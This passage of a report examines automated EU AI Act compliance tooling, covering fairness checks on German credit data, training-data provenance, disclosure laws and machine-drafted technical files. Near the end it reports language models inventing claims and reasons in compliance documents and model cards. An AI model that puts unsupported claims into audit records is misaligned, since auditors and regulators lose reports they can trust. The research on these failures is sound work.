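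The class balance is 300 bad loans divided by 700 good ones. Checking this ratio guards against a dataset with too few examples of one kind for the model to learn from.

The age check failed with a ratio of 0.286, and the tool opened an item for it in the plan of action. Block mode would have stopped training there, but the researchers let it continue and left the age gap for a later round. They do not describe how they grouped the ages, which strongly affects the ratio. *Debiasing Credit Scoring using Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) divided the same borrowers into those aged 25 to 60 and everyone else. Its counts give a ratio of 0.78 or 0.89, depending on the outcome, and both would pass the 0.50 threshold for age. A ratio as low as 0.286 probably comes from much smaller age groups, where a few loans can change the rate a lot. The researchers also give no reason for setting the age threshold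 below the 0.80 used for gender.

The researchers corrected the data for gender by reweighting it. Each loan's weight is the share its combination of gender and outcome would have if the two were unrelated, divided by the share it actually has. Women are 31 percent of the borrowers and 70 percent of all loans are good, so good loans to women would make up 21.7 percent of the total if gender and outcome were unrelated. They actually make up 20.1 percent, so each gets a weight of 1.08. Each bad loan to a woman gets a weight of 0.85. After weighting, women and men both have a good-loan rate of exactly 70 percent, and the model no longer learns a difference between them from the overall rates.

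The trained model's predicted rates for women and men differed by 1.2 percentage points, well within the limit. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues describe this as a drop, but they don't report the difference or the accuracy without reweighting, so a reader cannot tell how much the correction reduced the difference or lowered accuracy.

The accuracy threshold is very lenient for this dataset. Since 70 percent of the loans are good, a model that approved everybody would score 0.70, exactly the threshold, and would treat women and men identically. Accuracy also counts both kinds of error equally. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), the original documentation, specifies that approving a bad customer counts as five times worse than refusing a good one. By that measure, approving all 1,000 borrowers incurs 1,500 penalty points, and refusing them all incurs 700.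 A compliance officer who had chosen this measure instead of accuracy would have had a much stricter test.

### The gender check by hand

The paper's results table gives a gender ratio of 0.818, which passes. The text beside it gives a "positive rate" of 35.16 percent for women and 27.68 percent for men, a ratio of 0.787, which fails at the same threshold. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues do not comment on the difference.

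The percentages in *Debiasing Credit Scoring* are the shares of women and men with bad credit. The dataset's documentation uses code 1 for good credit and code 2 for bad. The paper divides the 310 women into groups of 201 and 109, and the 690 men into groups of 499 and 191. The percentages come from the smaller groups, because 109 out of 310 is 35.16 percent and 191 out of 690 is 27.68 percent. These two groups total 300, the number of bad loans. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) reports the same percentages as default rates, and *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports them as the shares of bad customers.

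The "positive" outcome in the paper's breakdown is a bad loan. (The two labels are easy to confuse. *Debiasing Credit Scoring* swaps them, listing 700 bad risks and 300 good ones instead of 700 good and 300 bad.) Dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives a different verdict for each outcome.

| Outcome counted as favourable | Women | Men | Ratio | Verdict at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad credit | 35.16% | 27.68% | 0.787 | Fail |
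| Good credit | 64.84% | 72.32% | 0.897 | Pass |

Both rows use the same loans, metric and threshold. The policy file cites the Four-Fifths Rule, which compares the rates at which groups are selected for something they want, so good credit is the sensible choice of favourable outcome and 0.897 is the better answer. But none of the 16 properties records which outcome counts as favourable or how the software formed the groups, so an auditor with only the policy and the ratio could not reconstruct the verdict.

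Neither row explains the 0.818. It probably comes from the column the check uses, which combines sex with marital status. In the public data file, divorced or separated men have the lowest rate of good credit, with 30 good loans out of 50 (60.0 percent), and single men have the highest, with 402 out of 548 (73.4 percent). Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.818. If the tool compared the column's categories this way, its gender check compared two groups of men.

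More fundamentally, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected edition of the dataset, warns that a borrower's sex cannot be determined from the column, because single men share a code with women who are or have been married. The "310 women" therefore include an unknown number of men. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) found that fairness researchers were still using the column as a record of sex years after the correction appeared.

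The corrected edition also states that the loans date from 1973 to 1975, that the bank granted all of them, and that the sample contains a far higher share of bad loans than the bank's real business did. The data record who repaid but not whom the bank turned away, so even a correctly computed ratio would not reveal discrimination in the bank's decisions.

These mistakes matter little in a software demonstration, but a real provider could make them with its own data. The hash would confirm that the tool had read the right file, and the results would be valid OSCAL with a pass for gender. Finding the error requires someone who knows what the columns mean.

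### A medical model and the author's reading of the law

The second test used a model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in body scans. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues downloaded the model's published weights (its parameters), as a hospital or device maker might, rather than training it themselves. They ran the tool while the model processed scans. The controls covered sensitivity, specificity, and the overlap between the model's outlines and the reference outlines for patients of different ages and genders. The test produced 37 rows of results.

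The paper does not report the values in those rows, the thresholds or the number of patients, so the test shows that the software also works with a very different kind of model, but not how well that model performed. The tool hashed the weights and listed 47 software dependencies, but it could not record anything about the original training, a gap the Italian bank also faces.

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues classify this system under Annex III, point 5(a) of the Act, which covers systems used by or for public authorities to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare. Software that outlines organs on a scan does not decide eligibility. It can instead be high-risk under Annex I, as a medical device or a safety component of one.

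The duties for products under Annex I start eight months later than those for Annex III systems. Providers of systems under point 5 of Annex III carry out the conformity assessment themselves, whereas a medical device is high-risk under Annex I only if the law on medical devices requires an outside body to assess it. A company that put the wrong point into its policy file would repeat the mistake in every record the pipeline generated, and could plan for the wrong deadline and the wrong assessment.

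### Governance-as-Code

In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) apply the same idea to generative systems such as chatbots and continue the checks after release. They translate Articles 9 to 15 and some related duties into 43 pass-or-fail criteria in Rego, a language for writing rules that the free program Open Policy Agent can evaluate.

The criteria are checked at three points. Fifteen are checked before deployment, when engineers change the system. They cover the risk register and the origin of the data, with separate rules for the base model, the fine-tuning data and the documents that a chatbot looks up. Another fourteen are checked at the deployment gate, where a failure can stop the release. These cover bias in the outputs and resistance to attacks. The remaining fourteen are checked while customers use the system, and cover human oversight and logging.

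Checks at a single moment can miss problems, as one rule shows. The rule compares the hash of a chatbot's document collection with the hash from the last assessment and requires a new assessment if they differ. In one system that Paul and Nandy tested, the operator rebuilt the collection every week without a new assessment. After three rebuilds in six weeks, the share of false answers to a fixed set of 500 questions had risen from 3.2 to 7.1 percent, although the model had not changed.

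For robustness, Paul and Nandy calculate the threshold with a formula:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerance)

The threshold is the baseline minus the tolerance, or the floor if that is higher. The baseline is the performance the provider claimed in its technical documentation, and the tolerance is the largest drop it has declared acceptable. The floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. Suppose the floor is 90 percent and the provider declares a tolerance of 3 points. If it claims that its chatbot resists 95 percent of attacks, the threshold is 92 percent. If it claims only 85 percent, the threshold is 90 percent.

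The formula penalises a provider for overstating what its system can do. It also rewards modest claims, because a lower baseline lowers the threshold until it reaches the floor. The floor then determines the threshold, and for now the provider chooses the benchmark that sets the floor. A further rule requires the threshold to be no lower than the floor, but the formula already guarantees this, so the rule can only detect thresholds that were not calculated with the formula.

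Bias in free text is harder to express as a rule. Paul and Nandy send the chatbot the same request many times and change only a detail about the person, such as age or income. They then measure eight features of the answers, including how cautious the advice is, how strongly it recommends something, and how often it hedges. The system passes if no feature shows a statistically significant difference between groups. A small test detects only large differences, so a provider could make a pass more likely by sending fewer requests. The provider therefore needs to justify the number of requests as well as the threshold.

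The oversight rules have a similar problem. The chatbot's operator reviewed 50 of its 12,000 daily answers. The rule calculated how many reviews were needed to detect a 5 percent deviation in quality with 95 percent confidence, and Paul and Nandy report that 50 was far too few. They do not give the required number, and their description is consistent with more than one. If 5 percent of answers are bad, 59 reviews give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Estimating the share of bad answers to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 reviews.

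Paul and Nandy compared the framework with manual audits by legal and engineering experts. The experts found eight problems in a chatbot that gave advice in a regulated field and four in a system that wrote marketing texts, and the framework found all twelve. With the framework, the chatbot audit took 18 hours of work instead of 72, and people spent 14 of the 18 reviewing failures that the software had flagged. The checks before release added about 45 minutes to each deployment.

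A perfect match on twelve problems in two systems is encouraging but hard to judge, because the paper does not report whether Paul and Nandy wrote the criteria before they knew the audit results, whether the software raised any false alarms, or how long it took to write the 43 rules and adapt them to each system. After subtracting the time spent on the rules, a single audit may save much less than 54 hours, though the saving could grow as a company reuses the rules over many releases.

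### Who chooses the metric and the threshold?

The best argument for automatic checks is that engineers can find problems while they are still cheap to fix. The credit test ran three of its five controls before training began. This saves only seconds with a small statistical model, but when a model trains for weeks, finding a fault in the data on the first day could save most of the budget. Automatic checks also make it practical to test every retrained version.

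The evidence on cost is weaker because, apart from Paul and Nandy's 54 hours, most figures come from other fields or are forecasts. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues quote savings of 40 to 70 percent from earlier research on regulatory technology, but did not measure their own tool's costs. NIST's *Open Security Controls Assessment Language* suggests that automation can cut audit times from months to minutes. None of FedRAMP's 2025 authorisations used the format, so they cannot be used to confirm this.

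The main objection is that the provider picks the metric, the groups, the threshold and the mode, and can pick ones that its system already passes. In the credit test, for example, a provider could choose an age threshold of 0.50 instead of 0.80, accuracy instead of cost, or good credit instead of bad.

If an authority sets the numbers instead, companies may aim only to meet them. FedRAMP used to prescribe most of the values in its security controls, such as how often a company must repeat a task. According to FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026), almost no company tried to do better than the prescribed value. If a task was required every 30 days, companies aimed for 30 days, even where their commercial service might do it daily. FedRAMP has therefore removed most of these values, and companies now record their own for review.

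The comparison with AI is limited because the incentives differ. A cloud company benefits from documenting a task it already performs every day, but a lender whose model treats women badly benefits from choosing a metric that hides this.

Both papers answer the objection by requiring the provider to record the reason for its choice, so that others can challenge it. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues have a property for this, and Paul and Nandy store every input to the robustness formula with its source. This is better than leaving an unexplained number in a script. The justification in the gender check, for example, cites a rule that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses for hiring. An auditor can reasonably ask why that rule should govern lending in Europe, but could not have asked this if the file had contained only "0.8".

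Recording the choice early also helps with Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A dated policy file in version control can show that the company chose 0.80 before it saw the result, but it doesn't show how many runs the company made before one passed.

A justification field accepts any text, however, so its usefulness depends on who reads it. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires independent verification and validation of every control, including those whose values the company now sets itself. Under the AI Act, the provider of a credit-scoring system carries out its own conformity assessment, and nobody outside the company has to read the justification before the system goes on sale.

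## How much can be recorded about where training data came from?

An automatic check works from the data file as given, so it carries over any mistake in the original documentation, such as the one about borrowers' sex in the German credit data. A dataset's history starts with the people who wrote, collected and labelled the material, and much of that work happens where no training tool can record it.

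Suppose the company with the recruitment model adds 20,000 CVs from a public careers website and pays a contractor to label each one with an occupation. Its software can record many of the details, but people have to supply the rest.

| Subject | What software can record by itself | What a person has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Web address, time of download, file hash | Who wrote the CVs, and whether the website had the right to publish them |
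| Terms | A copy of the website's licence page on that day | Whether the licence covers training, and whether the applicants consented |
| Preparation | Filters applied, number of rows before and after | Why the team chose those filters |
| People | Number of CVs, values in the age column | Which kinds of applicant never use the website |
| Labels | Each label, with the time and the labeller's account | The labellers' instructions, and how they handled doubtful cases |

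Software can infer some of the facts in the last column. For example, it could estimate the share of women from first names, or search the licence page for the word "commercial". These inferences can be wrong, so they should be marked as inferred in the record.

### Croissant, a dataset description that software can read

*Croissant* (2024) presents a common format for describing datasets that companies and academics developed together. The format builds on schema.org, a vocabulary that websites already use to describe their contents to search engines. The four layers of a Croissant description cover general facts about the dataset (such as its name and version), its files, how their contents form records (for instance, which image belongs to which row of a table), and the meaning of the data.

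The description does not change the format of the data. Search engines can use it to find the dataset, and common training software such as PyTorch can use it to load the data. Loading also tests part of the description, since a wrong file or column name causes an error that somebody has to fix, but it does not detect a wrong licence.

*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) introduces an extension that adds fields for facts people have to supply. The table shows part of a record for the CVs, with invented values. The right-hand column is explanatory and not part of the record.

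| Field | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| name | Public CVs, version 2 | Typed by an engineer |
| encodingFormat | text/csv | Read from the file |
| sha256 | 4fa0… | Computed from the file |
| license | CC BY 4.0 | Copied from the careers website |
| rai:dataCollection | Downloaded in May 2026; CVs under 100 words dropped | Typed by an engineer, partly from the download log |
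| rai:dataAnnotationProtocol | Two labellers per CV, written guide version 3 | Reported by the contractor |
| rai:dataBiases | Few applicants over 55 | Estimated by an analyst |

The file presents the hash and the licence in the same form, although the hash is practically certain and the licence is a secondhand claim. An auditor would need to know who supplied each statement, when, and on what basis.

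### Missing and wrong licences

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) reports an audit in which legal and machine-learning experts manually checked the licence statements for 44 collections containing 1,858 text datasets. Developers use such datasets for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions or do a particular job. The experts found that on widely used hosting sites, more than 70 percent of the licences were missing and error rates were above 50 percent. They chose the collections for their popularity, so the figures are not estimates for datasets in general.

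A later audit by the same initiative, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), traced nearly 4,000 datasets back to their sources. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences themselves, but over 80 percent of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that restrict commercial use. The restrictions had evidently disappeared as people copied and repackaged the material.

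This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose a university publishes 5,000 dialogues for non-commercial research only. A volunteer combines them with nine other datasets, uploads the bundle to a hosting site, and selects a licence that allows any use. A company downloads the bundle, and its software copies the licence into a Croissant file, then into the AI bill of materials, and then into the technical documentation. Every copy is exact and every hash matches. An auditor finds that the three documents agree with one another and with the hosting site, but all four contain the licence that the volunteer wrongly selected.

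The software copied the licence perfectly, so to find the mistake someone has to go back to the university's own terms, save a copy of them, and record who read them and when. Once the company knows about the mistake, it can use a lineage graph to see which models used the bundle. Without one, a correction may never reach the people who need it, as happened with the German credit data.

### Data on the scale of the web

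A company can check ten datasets by hand, but not the billions of web pages used to train large language models. The size of this training data is usually given in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At an average of 1,000 tokens per document, ten trillion tokens come to 10 billion documents. A 300-byte record for each document would have room for a web address, a time, a hash and a few filter results. The records would take up 3 terabytes, compared with about 40 for the text itself, so storage isn't the main obstacle to keeping them.

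Human judgement takes far more work. If somebody spent one minute checking the licence of each document, the job would take about 100,000 working years. For most documents, a company can therefore record only what software observes or guesses.

Even the automatic part is hard to maintain, because web data goes through several steps that break the link between a document and its source.

Developers deduplicate training data because repeated text wastes computation and makes a model more likely to memorise passages. If a newspaper article also appears on thirty other websites, the software may keep one of those copies instead of the original. The record then gives the correct address of a site that had no right to the article, and the newspaper won't find the article by searching for its own domain. To prevent this, the developer has to keep the addresses of the discarded copies as well.

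Developers mix training sources in unequal proportions. They might train a model on an encyclopedia three times but on only half the pages from a web crawl, so the record needs these proportions as well as a list of files. Software then cuts the documents up and joins the parts into blocks of equal length. One block can contain parts of several documents, so each part needs an identifier that stays with it, like the row hashes that OriginBlame stores.

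Some training text is synthetic, meaning that another AI model wrote it. The pipeline can record that model's name, the instructions it received and the date. The text also depends on the model's own training data, but no hash connects a generated sentence to the documents that influenced it. If another company made the model, any records of that training data are held by that company.

Courts ask about individual works. The Law360 article *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a copyright case in which Meta had identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge doubted that the list was complete. Such a short list could result from missing records, a poor search or, conceivably, the use of only nine issues. A company with an identifier for every training document could give a much more convincing answer.

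### Three tiers of data

Few companies that build on a large language model trained it themselves. Paul and Nandy therefore divide a system's data into three tiers and ask for more detail where the company has more control. Seven of their 43 automatic criteria cover these tiers.

For the base model, the software only checks that the supplier has published the summary of training content that Article 53 requires, and that a program can read it. For fine-tuning data, the company must record the source of every example, who labelled it, and which quality filters it passed. For the collection of documents that a chatbot looks up while answering, the company must record a hash of each version, the version of the model used for searching, and which passages the chatbot received for each question.

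Paul and Nandy base this division on the AI Act. The base model's supplier must provide the summary, and Article 11 requires only a general description of training data. They conclude that nobody can expect a downstream company to document billions of web pages it has never seen. They say this corrects an earlier version of their work.

The chatbot they tested passed the check on its base model because the required summary existed. The company had fine-tuned the model on 42,000 question-and-answer pairs written by experts, and it could name the source of 67 percent of them. The remaining pairs, nearly 14,000, came from a contractor with no documented quality process. The company could easily have avoided this by requiring the records in the contract. For the system that wrote marketing texts, the company had fine-tuned on 18 months of old advertising copy without recording which products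 or customer groups appeared most often.

This is a sensible way to divide the work, but the check on the base model is very weak. It confirms only that a summary exists, so its usefulness depends on how accurate and detailed the supplier's summary is. If the base model learned a prejudice from the web, even perfect records of the fine-tuning data will not reveal it, and the company has to find it by testing the system's answers.

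### The EU's public summary of training content

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format for these summaries, which providers of free and open-source models must also publish. The summary covers data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but not documents a system looks up while in use.

The template has three sections. The first identifies the provider and the model, and gives the languages, the latest date of collection and the amount of each type of data. The ranges for these amounts are very broad. For text, the provider ticks a box for under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion, and the middle range spans a factor of 10,000. The second section lists the sources, with more detail for some types than others.

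| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | Name and link for each "large" one; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it used any, and of what type (text, images and so on) |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Pages it crawled itself | Crawler names, purpose and behaviour; dates; types of content; the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content |
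| Users' data | Whether it used any, of what type, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | Names of the general-purpose models that generated it; information about any other models |

In the last section, the provider must describe how it finds and respects copyright opt-outs and what it does to remove illegal material. EU copyright law generally allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rights holder has opted out.

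A good pipeline can supply the sizes, dates and domains, but the disclosure thresholds leave out a great deal. A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3 percent of all public data of that type that the provider uses. For a provider with 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens, so the English Wikipedia, with under 10 billion, would not need to be named. Small companies may list only the top 5 percent of their domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

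Two models with the same training data could have very different summaries, depending on whether the provider crawled the web itself. A provider that did has to list the largest domains it crawled. A provider that downloaded the pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, gives the archive's name, a link and its general approach to selecting pages.

### The dispute over detail

Copyright holders want to know whether a company used their works, so that they can demand payment or sue. Developers reply that how they choose and mix data is a trade secret. After receiving over 430 responses to its first consultation, the European Commission settled on a compromise that does not require providers to list individual works or disclose the exact mixture. If a domain is missing from a provider's list, the Commission recommends but does not require that the provider answer questions from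 rights holders. The AI Office can check whether a provider filled in the template correctly, but will not check whether it used a particular work.

The treatment of licensed data shows the weakness of this compromise. The Commission asks for little detail because the rights holders, as parties to the agreement, already know about it. But a publisher may license an archive that contains the work of thousands of journalists and photographers, who cannot learn from the summary that their work was included.

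A case before the EU's Court of Justice shows why rights holders care where training data came from. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, is suing Google over the chatbot Gemini, and the Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice, among other things, about how the underlying models were trained. In the non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), one of the Court's legal advisers found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained the models on the publisher's articles, and considered the training questions inadmissible. A complete list of domains could have shown whether the publisher's site was used, but a list of the top 10 percent would do so only for a fairly large website. The list alone would not have been enough, however, because Szpunar also concluded that training is not an "online use" of a press publication.

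In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for every published summary and had found five by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since the template appeared. The researchers also wrote a 242-item checklist for judging the summaries, on the grounds that neither the template nor the Commission's guidelines explain how to assess their quality. Their count shows what companies did almost seven months before the AI Office could impose fines. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

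### California's AB 2013 and xAI's challenge

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI that the public in California can use, including systems released as far back as 2022. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve points. These include the sources or owners, the number of data points (a range is enough), whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and when it collected and first used them.

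Some of these points go further than the EU template. The developer must state whether the datasets include personal information and whether they include anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent. The law also defines training to include testing and validation, so it covers data that the EU summary leaves out. But it does not require developers to name large datasets or list domains. An earlier draft would have required a description of each dataset, whereas the law now requires a "high-level summary". The Californian law firm ECJ asks whether a developer could now list its sources without linking any of them to a dataset, and argues that a single collective summary would go against the law's purpose.

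The published summaries suggest that large developers prefer to read the disclosure requirement as allowing a brief summary. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes OpenAI's summary, which groups the data for all its systems into broad categories: public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. The summary by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also names only broad groups. An illustrator could not learn from either summary whether the company had used a particular drawing.

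xAI nevertheless sued California in late 2025. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak about how it builds its chatbot, Grok, that the law is too vague, and that the loss of trade secrets would amount to the state taking its property. Even a partial list of sources, it says, could show rivals what to collect. California replies that the summaries are ordinary factual information about a product, and that xAI has not identified a single secret it would have to reveal.

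A federal judge refused in early March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge criticised xAI for relying on generalisations and hypothetical examples. xAI, now SpaceXAI, appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments on 18 November. One of the appeals judges asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. As of 28 November, the court had not published a decision, and the duty to disclose remains in force.

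The outcome of the case may depend on how much detail the law requires. If broad categories are enough, the trade-secret argument is weak because xAI has already published its own categories, but the summaries would do little to help anyone trace a work. Requiring more detail would make the summaries useful but also strengthen xAI's objections. LawAI, which studies the law on AI, warns that accepting xAI's free-speech arguments would also call into question many other transparency rules, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

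The penalties for violating AB 2013 are also unclear for now. The statute sets none of its own, and Popular AI identifies California's general unfair competition law as the likely way to enforce it.

### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they make public. Of the 20 questions about data, 12 cover how the company acquired it, including the five largest sources for each method (such as crawling or licensing). Three cover processing, and five cover properties such as size and languages.

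Companies in the index scored about 40 out of 100 on average, and training data was among the topics on which they disclosed least. The average was 58 a year earlier, but the researchers had since changed the questions and added companies, so the drop partly reflects a different test. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies. The index measures what companies publish, so a company with a low score may still have excellent internal records.

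IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's result makes it harder to argue that a company cannot stay in business if it discloses its data practices. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, as do the two companies ranked next, and business customers may demand this information before they buy. Five of the largest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little incentive to earn a very good one.

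No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports results on. This is one of the few questions about data that software can largely answer without human help, by comparing the test questions with the training text. But the company has to keep the text, or at least hashes of suitably short passages, because a hash of a whole file can't show whether the file contains a particular test question.

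## Can the technical file be written automatically?

The technical file for a high-risk system covers far more than the public summary of training data, including the system's purpose and the plan for monitoring it after release. A training pipeline already holds some of this information. Researchers have tried using language models to write much of the rest, with mixed results.

### Annex IV, item by item

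Annex IV has nine points in the text the European Commission publishes. The table sorts their contents by where the information can come from. A person still has to check and complete anything software drafts.

| Annex IV item | A pipeline can fill in | Software can draft | People have to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1(a) Purpose, provider, version | Version number, earlier versions | – | Intended purpose |
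| 1(b) Interaction with other hardware and software | List of connected programs | Description of each connection | Effects on compliance |
| 1(c) Software and firmware | Version numbers | Update requirements | – |
| 1(d)–(e) Forms of release, hardware | File formats, hardware used in tests | List of packages and downloads | Hardware the provider will support |
| 1(f)–(h) Photographs, user interface, instructions | – | Description of the interface, first version of the instructions | Photographs, final instructions |
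| 2(a) Development steps | Order of steps, outside models and tools | Account of the methods | Work done outside the pipeline |
| 2(b) Design | The quantity that training optimises | General logic of the system | Reasons, trade-offs, assumptions about the people affected |
| 2(c) Architecture, computing resources | Number of parameters, processor hours | How the components fit together | – |
| 2(d) Training data | Hashes, row counts, cleaning steps | Main characteristics | Terms of collection, labelling instructions |
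| 2(e) Human oversight | – | – | Assessment of the oversight measures |
| 2(f) Planned changes | – | – | Which changes, and how the system will stay compliant |
| 2(g) Validation and testing | Data, results, logs | Test report | Choice of metrics, signature |
| 2(h) Cybersecurity | Results of security scans | List of measures | Whether the measures are enough |
| 3 Capabilities, limits, control | Accuracy overall and by group | Known limits | Foreseeable harms, oversight |
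| 4 Suitability of the metrics | – | – | Reasons for choosing them |
| 5 Risk management | Failed checks | Entries for a risk register | Acceptance of the remaining risk |
| 6 Changes over the system's life | Dated list of changes | Summary | Which changes are relevant |
| 7 Harmonised standards | – | List of standards applied | Other solutions where the provider applied none |
| 8 EU declaration of conformity | – | Form with name and version | The declaration itself |
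| 9 Monitoring after release | Performance figures | – | The monitoring plan |

(Harmonised standards are European technical standards whose references the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal.)

Many items in the technical file need both a record and a judgement. For example, software can list the programs that exchange data with a recruitment model, but an engineer has to work out whether these connections could affect the system's functioning or compliance. Punzi and colleagues, who turned Annex IV into questions for providers, ask for both the list and the assessment.

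Training settings are the easiest thing to record, but Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simplifying software compliance* that the Act does not require a provider to disclose them. They turned an early draft of Annex IV, and the articles it refers to, into 65 yes-or-no questions. The largest group, 23 questions, covers risk management, and a provider can answer very few of these with data from a pipeline.

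Point 2(g) requires a responsible person to date and sign test reports. A pipeline could send each finished report to the engineer in charge of testing, who would read it and sign with a personal key. A signature made with a key stored on a server would identify only the server. If the report changes, the engineer has to sign again. A company that retrains its model every month would need at least twelve signatures a year, and the engineer may read the reports less carefully as the year goes on.

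### Which fields people leave empty

Public model cards show what developers tend to leave out when the law does not require it. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which follows an earlier analysis of 32,000 cards from the sharing site Hugging Face, examined a sample of 100 cards. More than 90 described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. Over 80 contained nothing on interpretability, or how people can understand the model's outputs. Many mentioned safety, bias and limitations, but few went into detail.

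For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a free program to generate AI bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The program found a licence for 73 percent of the models, training datasets for 39 percent, training settings for 25 percent, technical limitations for 17 percent and an assessment of safety risks for 10 percent. Almost every model had text in its description field, but this text was only a placeholder for all except 211 models. A check that counted filled fields would have marked the description as complete for nearly all of them.

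The program caused some of the gaps. It reported no intended use for any of the 97,940 models, but *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. The percentages are therefore better evidence of what software can extract from the cards than of what developers wrote.

Even careful developers leave the same kinds of fields empty. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) examines 48 model cards of at least 1,000 words, selected from those of the 1,000 most popular models. All 48 stated an intended use, but 14 gave no results for individual groups or conditions, 44 gave none for combinations of them (such as older women), and 45 did not explain their decision thresholds, the scores at which a model's answer changes from no to yes. Point 3 of Annex IV requires accuracy figures for specific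 groups, so a provider that copied its model card into the technical file would often have to run new tests.

### A recorded value and a plausible sentence

Suppose the company with the recruitment model has to explain why it trained on ten years of applications instead of five. Its pipeline recorded the dates, but nobody recorded a reason. A language model reading the records might give a plausible one, such as "to capture hiring patterns across different economic conditions". But the engineer may have forgotten to set a start date when exporting the data. In the file, the language model's guess would look the same as a value copied from the training run.

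*AI Trust OS* (2026) describes software that checks a company's systems and turns the results into short statements, such as that a logging service is on. A language model instructed to act as an "elite compliance auditor" then uses these statements to write a full document on subjects including the EU AI Act. Because the model receives only the statements, it is likely to add claims that the checks don't support. If it writes that staff review the logs regularly, for example, it has made that up, because the check established only that logging was on.

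To measure how often a model adds content, Toma and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to rearrange the 48 cards under standard headings without adding anything. They compared each result with the original by hand and found invented or misread content in 147 of 1,440 subsections, or about 10 percent. The model never got the citation details wrong, but it made errors in two kinds of information that Annex IV needs people to supply. It added to or misread the intended users in 15 of the 48 cards, often with a list such as researchers, developers, businesses and educators, and it made up reasons for the choice of training data.

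In a second test, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new cards for the same models from their files and research papers. It had to cite a source for every piece of information and write "Insufficient information" where it found none. A panel of language models rated 26 of the 48 cards entirely correct and found one to three wrong sections, out of 34, in each of the others. About 60 percent of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size, and about 23 percent were claims the sources didn't support.

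This is a good result for a first draft, but it is probably somewhat inflated, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was also on the panel and the researchers did not check the panel's verdicts against the files. The model described the preparation of training data for 41 models, compared with 28 in the developers' own cards, because it found details in the papers that the developers had left out of their cards. But it could name the training datasets for only 31 models, while the developers, who knew things that were not in the files, had named them for 45.

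Newer models will probably make fewer copying errors. They still cannot find a reason that nobody wrote down, although they could prompt the engineer for it.

Plausible documentation is also easy to generate. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented high-risk systems. Legal experts rated how likely each excerpt was to resemble what a large European company might give its assessor, and the median rating was 4 out of 5. This suggests that an assessor should not take fluent, well-organised text as evidence that anyone did the work it describes. However, the experts did not have to tell real files from invented ones, so the study does not show that they would be fooled.

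### Can a language model find what is missing?

Sovrano and colleagues used language models mainly to check drafts. They wrote technical files for two prototypes, one that approves credit and one that predicts medical costs, using only IBM's public tutorials. Each draft lacked about half of the information needed to answer their 65 questions. They then put the questions to three tools. Two were the 2023 versions of ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4, which read the document and scored each answer from 1 to 5. The third, DoXpert, finds the paragraphs closest to each question and has ChatGPT 4 answer from those alone, citing them.

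The researchers filled the gaps, which roughly doubled the files to about 20 pages each. Three legal experts then answered the same questions about the final versions. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and cover both systems.

| Tool | Gaps found in first drafts (of 67) | False alarms in first drafts (63 items present) | Same answer as most experts on final files (of 130) |
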